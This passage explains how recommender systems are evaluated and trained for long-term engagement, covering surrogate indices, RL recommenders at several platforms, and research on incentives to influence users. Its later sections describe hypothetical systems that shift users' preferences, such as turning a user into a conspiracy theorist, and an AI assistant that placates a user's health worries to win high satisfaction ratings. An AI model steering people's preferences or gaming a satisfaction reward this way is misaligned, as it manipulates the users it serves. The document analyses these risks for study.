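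Either condition can fail. In the example above, two weeks of engagement data look good, but the new ranking keeps driving people away after the test ends. Any permanent change to a recommender has this problem, because it continues to affect users after the early measurements stop. A hidden cause can also distort the formula. People with a lot of free time watch more this week and are also more likely to be around in six months, so past data overstate how much an extra hour of watching improves retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the worst result, the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

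The best-known check comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 200 past tests of personalisation algorithms, which had compared 1,098 new variants with the existing version. It predicted each variant's effect over 63 days from its first 14 days and compared the predictions with the measured effects. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was positive, negative or too small to tell. Relying on the predictions would have meant approving 65% of the variants that were clearly positive at 63 days and none that were clearly harmful. Of all the variants approved this way, 79% were clearly positive.

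The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks. About 79% of the variants had no clear effect at 63 days, so an analyst could have matched that share by writing "no clear effect" every time. The outcome was also an average over all 63 days, 22% of which were the 14 days used to predict it. The invented ranking in the table would also have passed this check, since it is still 1.1% ahead in week 9. The exercise supports using two weeks of data instead of nine on Netflix, which is useful to a company that wants to run more tests, but it can't show what happens after the ninth week.

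Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, examined 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found signs that both surrogate assumptions failed. They propose learning from past experiments instead of past users. Their method uses earlier tests whose effects developed similarly over the first 20 days to predict a new test's effect on day 55. This works because effects were steadier over time than the underlying measures, but it requires many completed long tests, which few platforms have.

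A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once teams try to improve the surrogate itself. One specialist gave the example of a platform where people active on day 7 are usually still active on day 60. If staff then send everyone a notification every seven days, more people will be active on day 7, but activity that day may no longer predict activity on day 60.

### A campaign for sleep that increased late-night use

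In all these methods, the system under test is more or less fixed. But a recommender also learns from the test itself, and one field experiment suggests how much that can matter. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a fixed bonus to these clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once one of the clips appeared in their feed. Everyone else got the normal ranking.

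The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group. About 18.5% of the treated users received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its overall use was 2.18% higher. The table shows both effects by week. Its figures for the campaign are slightly lower because they come from a separate calculation.

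| | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Overall use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | no clear effect |

The late-night effect is statistically clear in every week. The overall effect is borderline after the campaign and disappears after week 6. Both effects are averaged over all treated users, the large majority of whom never received a clip. For users who received one because of the campaign, the researchers estimate that this single short video raised late-night use by 93%.

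Treated users who never opened the app at night during the campaign showed no change, as expected if the clips were responsible. Among users with no late-night use in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treated group. This is a faint sign that the message worked on some people, but it could easily be chance.

Luo and colleagues attribute the overall increase to the recommender. In their account, it had been showing some users less celebrity-related content than they would have watched, and the mistake wasn't visible in its log, as in Besbes and colleagues' model of niche items. The campaign changed what the recommender showed. Users responded, their responses went into the training data, and the feed stayed different after the bonus ended.

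The researchers express this as a simple model. Let m₀ be the system's estimate of a user's interest in a category, from 0 to 1, and θ the user's true interest. New evidence with weight ω moves the estimate by ω × |θ − m₀|. Changing the policy takes resources, so the platform does it only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold Δ. Suppose the estimate is 0.3, the true interest is 0.7 and Δ is 0.1. Ordinary browsing produces little evidence. If ω is 0.1, the estimate moves by 0.04 and the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2 and the feed changes.

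If this is right, the feed should have shifted towards the kinds of video that celebrity fans were already being shown, and it did. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games in treated users' feeds rose by 3.9% and that of anime by 2.5%, while that of books fell by 2.4%. Across 38 categories, those more closely associated with celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain more.

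People shown the clips watched a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category, and the increase had no significant connection with celebrity content. If the clips had worked as advertisements, making viewers want more celebrity content, people should have become especially likely to watch celebrity-related videos when offered them. Live-stream viewing did not change, which counts against the idea that the clips made people fonder of the app. The researchers also expected the recommender to learn most about users who had previously been shown a moderate amount of celebrity content. Those users did see the largest increases in celebrity content, of 1.1% and 1.7%, but the differences between groups were too small to rule out chance.

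The change in the feed is well established, but its cause is less certain. The researchers inferred the model's learning from the platform's recommendations, without inspecting the model. A recommender that tracks its users also changes its recommendations when their tastes change, so a changed feed doesn't rule out a change in taste. Celebrity entertainment gained 0.6% in the later weeks, far less than games. If people watch different things at 3 a.m., more late-night use alone would also change the mix.

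The weeks after the campaign served as a post-period, since both groups were again under the same ranking rules. But the platform now had different histories for the two groups, so the same rules would produce different feeds. In a personalised recommender, a difference that remains in the post-period may therefore reflect a change in the users, a change in what the system has learned about them, or both. To separate the two, experimenters could show both groups the same non-personalised feed for a while, or delete the test period from the users' histories. The platform also trains its models on everyone's data, so some of what it learned from treated users may have affected the control group's recommendations, which would make the measured effect too small.

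### Retention and welfare

Every method so far measures what people do. Luo and colleagues describe the increase in viewing as a better match between users and videos, but leave open its effect on welfare. People may have enjoyed the extra viewing, and they may also have slept less because of it.

Platforms can survey their holdout groups, but the effects are hard to detect. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To reliably detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, a platform would need more than 150,000 responses from each group. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general well-being. The ranking may have had no effect, or a small effect on each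 of a very large number of people.

In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) tried to measure value more directly, using a random group of Facebook users whose feeds had carried no ads for up to nine years. They used an experiment in which people gave up their accounts to estimate how much users with and without ads gained from Facebook. In a sample of 53,083 people, they found no significant difference between the two groups. This method is closer to measuring welfare than counting visits is, but it relies on people's own valuation of the service, and someone who finds an app hard to stop using may also demand a high price for giving it up.

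## Training a recommender on long-run reward

Holdouts and surrogates help staff choose between finished versions of a recommender. Engineers have to include later rewards in training if the recommender itself is to pick items for their later effects. Delay and noise cause more trouble in training than in a test, because a test measures one change across a large group of users, while training requires estimating what each recommendation contributed. The methods companies have published look ahead anywhere from a few hours to about two months.

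### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one of YouTube's candidate generators, which selects videos from a catalogue of millions to be ranked. A neural network condenses the user's history into a state *s*, and the policy π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of selecting video *a* in that state.

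REINFORCE, the algorithm that trains this policy, takes a past recommendation from the log, adds up the rewards that followed, and adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the same choice more likely in the same state:

change in θ ∝ R × ∇ log π(a | s)

R is the discounted sum of rewards from that moment on, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the log of the video's probability fastest. Other things equal, a video followed by 40 minutes of watching gets an update twice as large as one followed by 20 minutes. The probabilities must add up to 1, so videos with small updates lose probability to videos with large ones. YouTube counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, long enough to credit a video with the rest of an evening's viewing but not with a visit the following week.

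Older versions of the model and YouTube's other recommenders made the choices in the log, but the update treats them as choices by the policy in training. Any video the older systems showed often would collect many pushes for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each push by an importance weight, π(a | s) / β(a | s), where π is the new policy's probability of choosing the video and β is their estimate of the older systems' probability of choosing it. If the older systems chose a video 1% of the time and the new policy would choose it 3% of the time, each logged choice of that video counts three times. In one simulation, ten items were worth 1 to 10 points and the log came from a policy that favoured the worst of them. Training with the weights produced a policy that picked the best item every time, compared with about 4.5% of the time without them.

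Later rewards in the log also depend on what the older systems recommended next. An exact correction would multiply in a ratio for every later choice, but such products vary widely. Ten ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024, and ten ratios of 0.5 multiply to about 0.001. Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current choice. This makes training steadier, but the policy learns what followed each video under the old recommendations, which may differ from what would follow under its own. They also cap the ratio at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 cut watch time by 0.52%, perhaps because the model learned too much from a few lucky results. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction over several steps for rewards within a session. No ratio can correct for videos that the older systems never showed,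 so YouTube also draws some nominations at random from the likelier candidates.

The "top-K" correction deals with the fact that YouTube shows many videos at once. Plain REINFORCE tends to put almost all the probability on the single best item. If the system instead draws K videos from the policy, a given video appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ, and training on that quantity multiplies each push by

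K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

With K = 16, the usual update to a good video's probability is multiplied by nearly 16 when that probability is 0.1%, by 3.3 when it is 10%, and by 0.08 when it is 30%, at which point the video is almost certain to appear anyway. The remaining probability can then go to other good videos.

In live tests, the importance weights nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos. People watched 0.53% more videos, with no clear change in total watch time. Adding the top-K correction then raised watch time by 0.85%.

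Neither gain can be attributed to looking ahead, because both versions in each test used the same reward over the same 4 to 10 hours and differed only in the corrections. The 0.85% gain is evidence for a better way of filling a page, not for a longer horizon. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that the YouTube team never compared discount factors, and that in the team's simulations a recommendation doesn't affect the user's later state.

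### SlateQ and the value of a whole list

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, came closer to testing the horizon itself. Their method, SlateQ, estimates a *Q-value*, the immediate reward plus the discounted later reward expected from an action if the system then carries on as usual. This is difficult because each action is a whole list, or slate, and choosing ten items from 1,000 candidates gives more than 10²³ possible lists, far too many for any log to cover.

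SlateQ avoids this with two assumptions. The user picks one item from the list or none, and what happens next depends only on that pick. The value of list A in state s is then an average of its items' values, weighted by the chance P that the user picks each one:

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) × Q(s, i)

Suppose a page offers two videos. The user picks the first with probability 0.5, the second with 0.3 and neither with 0.2, and the long-run values of these outcomes are 6, 10 and 4. The page's expected long-run value is then 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8. An ordinary click model supplies the probabilities, so the system only has to learn a long-run value for each item.

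Temporal-difference learning lets the recommender learn these values without waiting to observe all of a user's later visits. When someone watches a video and later opens the homepage again, the training target for that video is the engagement it got plus the discount factor γ times the estimated value of the new page. That estimate already includes a prediction about the visit after that, so information about later visits spreads back to earlier ones, one visit at a time. However, an error in one estimate also carries over into the estimates trained on it.

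The second assumption leaves out any effect of items the user saw but didn't choose. Ie and colleagues acknowledge that an unclicked thumbnail can make someone curious later, but they consider the omission a reasonable simplification where such effects are small. For the same reason, the model wouldn't account for a page of lurid thumbnails putting people off the app.

For three weeks, the team gave a small share of YouTube users a homepage ranker that used long-run engagement in place of immediate engagement. The other terms in the score, the network's design and its inputs stayed the same, so this test is much better evidence for looking ahead than the REINFORCE tests. The increase in engagement time per session was consistent and statistically significant, but the paper shows its size only in a chart.

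It is also unclear how far ahead the ranker looked. The ranker discounted rewards by elapsed time instead of by number of visits, multiplying a reward that arrives t hours later by γ^(t/c), and it cut off each user's history after N days. Ie and colleagues give no values for c or N.

In their simulations, where the settings are known, a version with γ = 1 got up to 5% more engagement than a myopic one and recommended higher-quality items. It favored quality because the simulated users stayed longer when the items were better, and the same algorithm would have learned to recommend junk if junk had kept them longer.

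### Rewarding return visits at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trains its recommender on how soon people come back. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) kept the app's existing prediction models and trained a policy to combine them. At each request, the policy sets eight weights between 0 and 4 for predictions such as watch time, likes and comments. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. X also ranks posts by a weighted sum of predictions, but Kuaishou's weights vary by user and request.

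The policy tries to minimise the gaps between sessions. If T₁ is the time from the end of this session to the start of the next, T₂ the gap after that, and so on, the quantity to minimise is

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

with γ = 0.95, or an effective horizon of 20 sessions. For someone who opens the app four times a day that is five days, and for someone who opens it once a day it is nearly three weeks. Requests within a session carry no discount. At 0.95 per request, a return after 50 requests would count for only 8% of its value, and the policy would learn little from it.

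Return times are a poor training signal, and much of the design compensates for their flaws. People come back early or late because of holidays, news or work, so Cai and colleagues divide the time a user takes to return by the time predicted for that user. Returning after eight hours then counts as a success if the prediction was sixteen hours and a failure if it was four. Very active users return quickly whatever they have watched and would dominate the training data, so they get a separate policy. The reward also arrives hours or days late, when the policy has often changed, so the team gives less weight to examples that no longer resemble what the current policy would do.

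The reward also includes an immediate term for watch time and interactions, with the same weight as the return-time term. The deployed system therefore optimises a mixture of immediate engagement and later return visits.

The live test compared this approach with a method that finds good weights by trial and error. After about 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often, daily users were up 0.2% and next-day retention was up 0.053%. Much of the gain came between day 80 and day 100, so a two-week test would have shown little of it. But the two groups differed in both training method and objective, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

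Tests in a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs do separate the effect of a longer horizon from that of the remedies for noise, bias and delay. With a stripped-down version of the method, raising γ from 0 to 0.9 shortened the average time to return by about an hour, from 2.001 to 1.961 days. Adding the remedies shortened it by a further 1 hour 40 minutes, so in this simulator they did more than the longer horizon.

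Facebook took a similar approach to notifications. Its system decided whether to send or drop each one, with a reward for later activity and a penalty for sending. According to Rawat, the new policy at first did no better than the old one in A/B tests, because it had learned only from the old system's choices. It improved as it began to train on its own choices.

### Rewarding habits at Spotify and Netflix

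A return visit is hard to credit to any one recommendation. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* compares the problem to measuring what a single unhealthy meal does to lifetime health. If someone is still listening to a podcast after two months, the credit might belong to the banner where they found it, the reminders that followed, or the playlist that got them to open the app that day. Separate teams run those parts of the app, and each tunes its own part for immediate results.

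Spotify made the question smaller. Instead of predicting all of a user's later listening, its model predicts how often the user will return to the recommended show, and scores each show as

chance of a first listen × (1 + expected later days with the show)

over 60 days. Suppose show A has a 10% chance of a first listen and listeners typically come back on 2 later days, while show B has a 6% chance and 9 later days. (The figures are invented.) A scores 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 and B scores 0.06 × 10 = 0.60. The old system, which looked only at the first listen, would have picked A. To estimate the later days, Spotify used people who had discovered each show more than 60 days earlier, anywhere in the app.

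The first test made a single recommendation to each user, in a banner on the home screen. For 63% of users, the choice of show depended on the test group. Among those users, the new score led to fewer first listens but 81% more minutes with the recommended show over 60 days. A second test changed a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks. The gain in total podcast listening built up over weeks, reaching 1.7% by week 8. This gain is much smaller than 81% mostly because it is measured across all podcast minutes rather than minutes with one show.

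The score assumes that recommending a show affects only listening to that show. Its designers say this is probably false, since a good recommendation can displace other listening and a bad one can make people close the app. The rise in total podcast minutes is some evidence that new habits did not simply replace old ones. The assumption reduced the data Spotify needed by a factor of up to 120,000 in illustrative offline experiments.

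With a 60-day reward, the system also has to wait two months to learn how well a new show does. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) shortens the wait by updating a forecast of that reward as each day's listening data comes in.

Netflix bills monthly, so cancellations are an even slower signal. Its 2024 post *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* describes training on proxy rewards instead. Netflix adjusts the reward for a play according to what the member does afterwards, and uses a model to predict that behaviour when it isn't known yet. Finishing a season within a day counts as a strong sign of satisfaction, while a thumbs-down after finishing counts against the show. The learning algorithm is a bandit, so any foresight the system has comes from the reward. But finishing a season in a day may not be good for the viewer, since an impulsive self could produce the same viewing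 record in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

Teams can also search their logs for proxies. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looks at people who were active on at most one day a week for two weeks and then on at least three days a week for the next two. It compares what they did on the day in between with their own usual behaviour. Certain kinds of further exploration were associated with a faster return, and the paper treats rewards from that exploration as a valid stand-in for long-term engagement. But the evidence is a correlation, and people whose interest has already revived may both explore more and come back sooner.

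### How far the systems of 2025 and 2026 look ahead

Several of the largest recent deployments are *generative recommenders*, which are designed like language models. Each item has a short code, and the model uses a user's history to generate the codes of the items to recommend, piece by piece. According to *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026), reinforcement learning is usually a second stage of training.

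Kuaishou's version, *OneRec* (2025), generates the videos for a session as one list. A reward model scores the generated lists, and further training makes high-scoring lists more likely than low-scoring ones. The later *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports better results than existing systems but calls its reward design "still very rudimentary". *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system for Kuaishou's shopping services that serves over 400 million people a day and takes its reward from the ranking model.

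Such a system's time horizon can be no longer than that of the model that scores its output. If the ranking model predicts clicks and purchases, reinforcement learning trains the generator to find items that people will click and buy now.

*SWIM* (2026) covers the last step in Kuaishou's main feed, where a model picks the best of about 70 possible lists. Training the model on the outcome of whole sessions raised time in the app by 0.351% in a seven-day test. Users average more than two hours a day, so the increase is roughly 25 seconds a day per user. A seven-day retention measure, which the team checked but did not train on, rose by 0.048%.

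| System | What training rewards | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, REINFORCE (2018) | Clicks and watching | 4–10 hours |
| YouTube, SlateQ (2019) | Engagement | Up to an unpublished number of days |
| Kuaishou, retention (2023) | Short gaps between sessions, plus immediate engagement | About 20 sessions |
| Spotify, podcasts (2023) | Days with the recommended show | 60 days |
| Kuaishou, OneRec (2025) | Reward model's score for a list | One session |
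| Kuaishou, OneMall (2026) | Ranking model's score | As far as that model predicts |
| Kuaishou, SWIM (2026) | Outcome of a session | One session |

The newer systems in this group use more capable models but don't look further ahead than the older ones. Spotify still has the longest horizon, which it achieved by predicting one narrow outcome.

### Keeping providers that some users need

All these systems look ahead at a single user's future. But recommendations also affect which items will be available later, because sellers and creators who find no audience give up. Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, partly accounted for this by adding an estimate of each new product's future value to its usual click score. The estimate used a daily discount factor of 0.5, which gives an effective horizon of two days. Rawat reports that in a one-week test in 2021, page views of new products rose by 8.67%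 and the value of their sales by 18.03%.

*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) probably makes the best case for looking ahead. In its model, a provider needs a minimum level of engagement in each period to stay on the platform. A myopic recommender matches each user with the best provider for that user, but some providers then get too little engagement and leave.

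In an invented example, a recommender matches 100 users with two providers, each of which needs an audience of 30 to survive. Seventy-five users get 10 points of value a month from provider A and 9 from B. The other 25 get 10 from B and only 2 from A. Myopic matching sends 25 people to B, which closes after a month. Sending B five of the users who slightly prefer A as well would keep it open.

| | Total value, first month | Total value, each later month |
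|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets their favourite | 1,000 | 800 |
| Five users go to B instead | 995 | 995 |

The second policy is better at any monthly discount factor above 0.025, so even a little weight on the future is enough to favour it. The loss is also small. If the platform rotates the five places, each of the 75 gives up one point every 15 months. Mladenov and colleagues find such policies by solving a matching problem that maximises users' total value while ensuring that every provider worth keeping gets the audience it needs.

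Users' tastes never change in this model, so none of the gain can come from making people easier to please. Long-run training on engagement, by contrast, may get part of its gain by changing users.

The result depends on the numbers. If only 5 of the 100 users loved B and the rest valued it at 8, keeping B would require diverting 25 users to it and would yield 950 points a month, against 960 without it. Maximising the total would then mean letting B leave, at the expense of the five users who need it. A real platform would also have to estimate how much audience each provider needs and how much users value what they get.

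A platform can also influence supply without changing its rankings. *Enhancing Long-Term Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to decide which genres to suggest to creators. This method outperformed re-ranking in simulations where language models simulated the users and creators. The paper measures welfare as sustained clicks, so losing provider B would not lower this measure if B's former audience clicked just as often on A.

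## Predicting what a longer horizon will favour

A recommender with a longer horizon may show better content, change the user, or do both. An example with invented figures shows how the result depends on γ. Suppose an app must settle on one of three kinds of video for a user. With clickbait, the user watches for 10 minutes today but only 2 minutes a day from tomorrow on, because they stop trusting the app. With good content, they watch for 6 minutes every day. With taste-shaping content, they watch nothing today, but their tastes change so that they watch for 8 minutes a day from tomorrow on.

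Multiplying a discounted total by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average in minutes per day. Today gets a weight of 1 − γ, and all later days together get a weight of γ:

- clickbait: 10(1 − γ) + 2γ = 10 − 8γ
- good content: 6(1 − γ) + 6γ = 6
- taste-shaping content: 0(1 − γ) + 8γ = 8γ

| γ | Effective horizon | Clickbait | Good content | Taste-shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | 10 | 6 | 0 |
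| 0.4 | 1.7 days | 6.8 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 days | 5.2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 days | 2.8 | 6 | 7.2 |

The system favours clickbait when γ is below 0.5, good content when γ is between 0.5 and 0.75, and taste-shaping content when γ is above 0.75. So it favours good content only if the effective horizon is between two and four days.

The upper limit depends on L, the number of minutes a day the new taste brings. The new taste's average is Lγ, so good content wins when γ is between 0.5 and 6/L. At 10 minutes a day, that range shrinks to 0.5 to 0.6. Above 12 minutes a day it disappears, and raising γ moves the system directly from clickbait to taste-shaping. No discount factor then makes the system choose good content, so the designer has to change the reward or restrict what the system can show.

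A system needs a longer horizon to favour a slower change in taste. If the taste took ten days to form instead of one, and the app earned nothing in that time, the average would be 8γ¹⁰. That exceeds 6 only when γ is above 0.972, an effective horizon of about 35 days. Of the deployed systems described so far, only Spotify's clearly has a horizon that long.

### A user whose judgement changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out a general model of choices like these. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. Theirs has a family of them, written R_θ, where θ stands for the user's "cognitive state", meaning whatever preferences, beliefs and moods affect how the user rates things. An action can change θ as well as the outside world. A recommender that reinforcement learning trains on clicks then maximises

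R_θ₀(s₀, a₀) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂) + …

over H steps, where s is the state and a the action. Each term comes from the user as they are at that step, so the sum includes the approval of people the system has already changed. This is one of eight possible objectives that the paper compares.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy content at −100. Once he has seen some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing it to him, his original preferences return.

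| Horizon (steps) | Total if the system leaves Bob alone | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

When the system looks three or more steps ahead, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would have hated beforehand. If the system uses discounting instead of a fixed number of steps, the best policy switches to this one at γ = 0.55.

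Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more. Most people would judge the two cases differently, but they are mathematically identical, so a system that maximises this sum treats Bob and Diana alike. The model can predict that a long horizon will favour changing the user, but a person has to judge whether the change is welcome.

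### Three effects of the horizon

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether a shorter horizon makes a system safer. Some recommended short horizons to avoid creating an incentive to influence people. Others found harmful influence even with a one-step horizon, or found cases where a longer horizon removed it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and keeps all those that were possible at a shorter one. If teaching or manipulating someone takes at least N steps, a system that trains on fewer than N steps cannot carry it out.

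A longer horizon also gives the system more time to benefit from changing a user. Doing so usually means giving up some reward at first, such as the 6 minutes a day that good content would have produced while a taste was forming. The system makes up this loss only if its horizon includes enough later steps.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon also counts delayed harms. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline raises engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. The headline is the best choice at a horizon of one step, but at longer horizons the lost trust outweighs the initial engagement. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

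The best policy also depends on whether the horizon ends on a fixed date or moves forward with the user. If a fixed period ends at step H, the best policy in the clickbait example is to show real news until the last step and then clickbait, because the engagement it loses would have come after the period ends. A system that looks the same number of steps ahead from every new step never reaches a last step, and it keeps showing real news as long as it looks at least two steps ahead. A team that maximises engagement over a calendar month could therefore gain engagement by showing clickbait at the end of each month.

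These effects can combine so that influencing the user yields more total reward only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructed cases, leaving the user alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence gives the higher total at horizons from 6 to 15 steps and the lower total at all others. A designer who checked only horizons of 5 and 20 steps would not see that a horizon of 10 favours influence.

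A real platform also has many ways to influence users, each favoured over its own range of horizons. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen its horizon to get rid of clickbait, but make it long enough that encouraging addiction is rewarded. The same happens in the opening example at a γ of 0.75.

### When a long enough horizon guarantees influence

Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem for a simple class of cases. The user has two possible reward functions, the original θ₀ and the changed θ₁. The system can switch the user from θ₀ to θ₁ by taking a particular action in a state it is able to reach, and it can never switch them back. Nothing happens by chance, and there are finitely many states and actions. Let r̄ be the average reward per step over an unlimited future. If there is a policy π for which

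r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

then, for every sufficiently long horizon, all the best policies change the user. Here s′ is the state just after the switch, s₀ is the starting state, the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never makes the switch, and ε is a positive number. In words, if a changed user can bring in more per step than an unchanged user ever could, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile.

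In the proof, the system reaches the switch in a limited number of steps, and any loss on the way is fixed. After the switch, it gains more than ε per step on average over every policy that leaves the user alone, so it eventually overtakes them all. In the opening example, taste-shaping content loses 6 minutes to good content on the first day and gains 2 on each day after that. Without discounting, the two have equal totals after four days, and taste-shaping leads from the fifth. More generally, a change that loses C at the start and gains g per step makes up the loss C/g steps later. Designers can use this as a rough way to compare a suspected influence with a planned horizon.

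The theorem depends heavily on the condition that the user never changes back, and real tastes often fade. If the extra 2 minutes a day halved each day, they would add up to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 minutes, less than the 6 lost on the first day, so the change would lose more minutes than it gained over any horizon. The rise in late-night use after the celebrity bedtime clips also mostly faded within eight weeks. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which a system in training may never find.

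### The argument for an influence incentive

An *influence incentive* is a situation in which changing the user would raise the system's measured performance, whether or not the system learns to do it. The case for expecting one in recommenders that train on long-run engagement has four premises:

1. Recommendations affect what users want.
2. Some preferences bring more engagement than others.
3. The system can learn which recommendations lead to those preferences.
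4. Nothing in its objective counts against changing the user.

If all four are true, training will tend to produce a recommender that steers people towards the preferences that yield the most reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans trace the concern to the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

Few people dispute that recommendations have some effect on users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which changing what people saw altered their behaviour, moods, beliefs and preferences. Google's long experiments on ads also found that people's willingness to click changed slowly. The size of the effect is much less certain. According to the 2022 paper, nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*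 (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) found that what people watch on YouTube has mostly reflected their own preferences since 2019. The size matters because a system that changes users only slightly may never regain the engagement it lost in doing so. Showing people what they already like may also increase engagement so much more than changing them does that any gain from changing them can't be distinguished from random variation.

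The second premise is easy to support. Carroll and colleagues suggest that one preference might be more valuable to a platform than another because the platform has more content to satisfy it, or because people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. Changing a user's preferences can also benefit the user. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* says that retention at Pinterest, where people save images for projects such as decorating a room, depends partly on helping users find new uses for the site. Someone who comes for recipes and discovers gardening has changed in a way that benefits the platform, and probably doesn't mind. But the premise also requires that the system can lead this particular user to a more valuable preference, and can make up any engagement lost in doing so within the horizon.

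The third premise is the weakest for the systems that companies have described. A recommender can learn a slow influence only if its training connects what it showed in one week to what the user did several weeks later. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a system that aims for "long-term user engagement", but each of its training episodes ends when the user leaves the platform. The system could learn that certain videos put people in a mood to keep watching in the same session, but its reward does not reflect a taste that takes a month to form. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender had a similar limit because it looked only hours ahead. The *RecoMind* system also trains in a simulator, so it can learn only the kinds of influence that the simulated users can undergo.

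Such learning is possible with a longer horizon, but still difficult. Return visits are a noisy signal, and a gradual change in taste is hard to detect from them. Temporal-difference learning can piece together a long sequence from shorter ones, but only if the system's record of the user shows the change along the way. The record usually reflects the user's tastes to some degree, because it contains recent clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that designers can't avoid this by leaving out past responses, because reinforcement learning needs them to learn which recommendations work. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether the recommenders in use had learned to influence users in harmful ways over the long term.

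The fourth premise is mostly true of pure engagement objectives. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) describes most recommenders of this kind as rewarding clicks, viewing time or views, often with no term for satisfaction or emotional stability. Carroll and colleagues (2022) note that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

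Many platforms now reward more than engagement. YouTube uses satisfaction surveys, and *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes a system that subtracts points for behaviour that tends to precede poor long-term outcomes. These measures discourage clickbait, because a disillusioned user gives low ratings or leaves. They do little to prevent a change in the user that the user comes to approve of. In another example from the 2024 paper, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, whose training rewards her future satisfaction, has learned that calming her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but is truly satisfied, so a survey would give the assistant the top rating.

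The argument is strong when applied to what a long-horizon engagement objective would reward, but much weaker when applied to what existing recommenders have learned. A designer can't predict what a longer horizon will favour from the horizon alone, because each premise of the argument depends on facts about the users, the training data and the reward.

### Finding the path in a causal diagram

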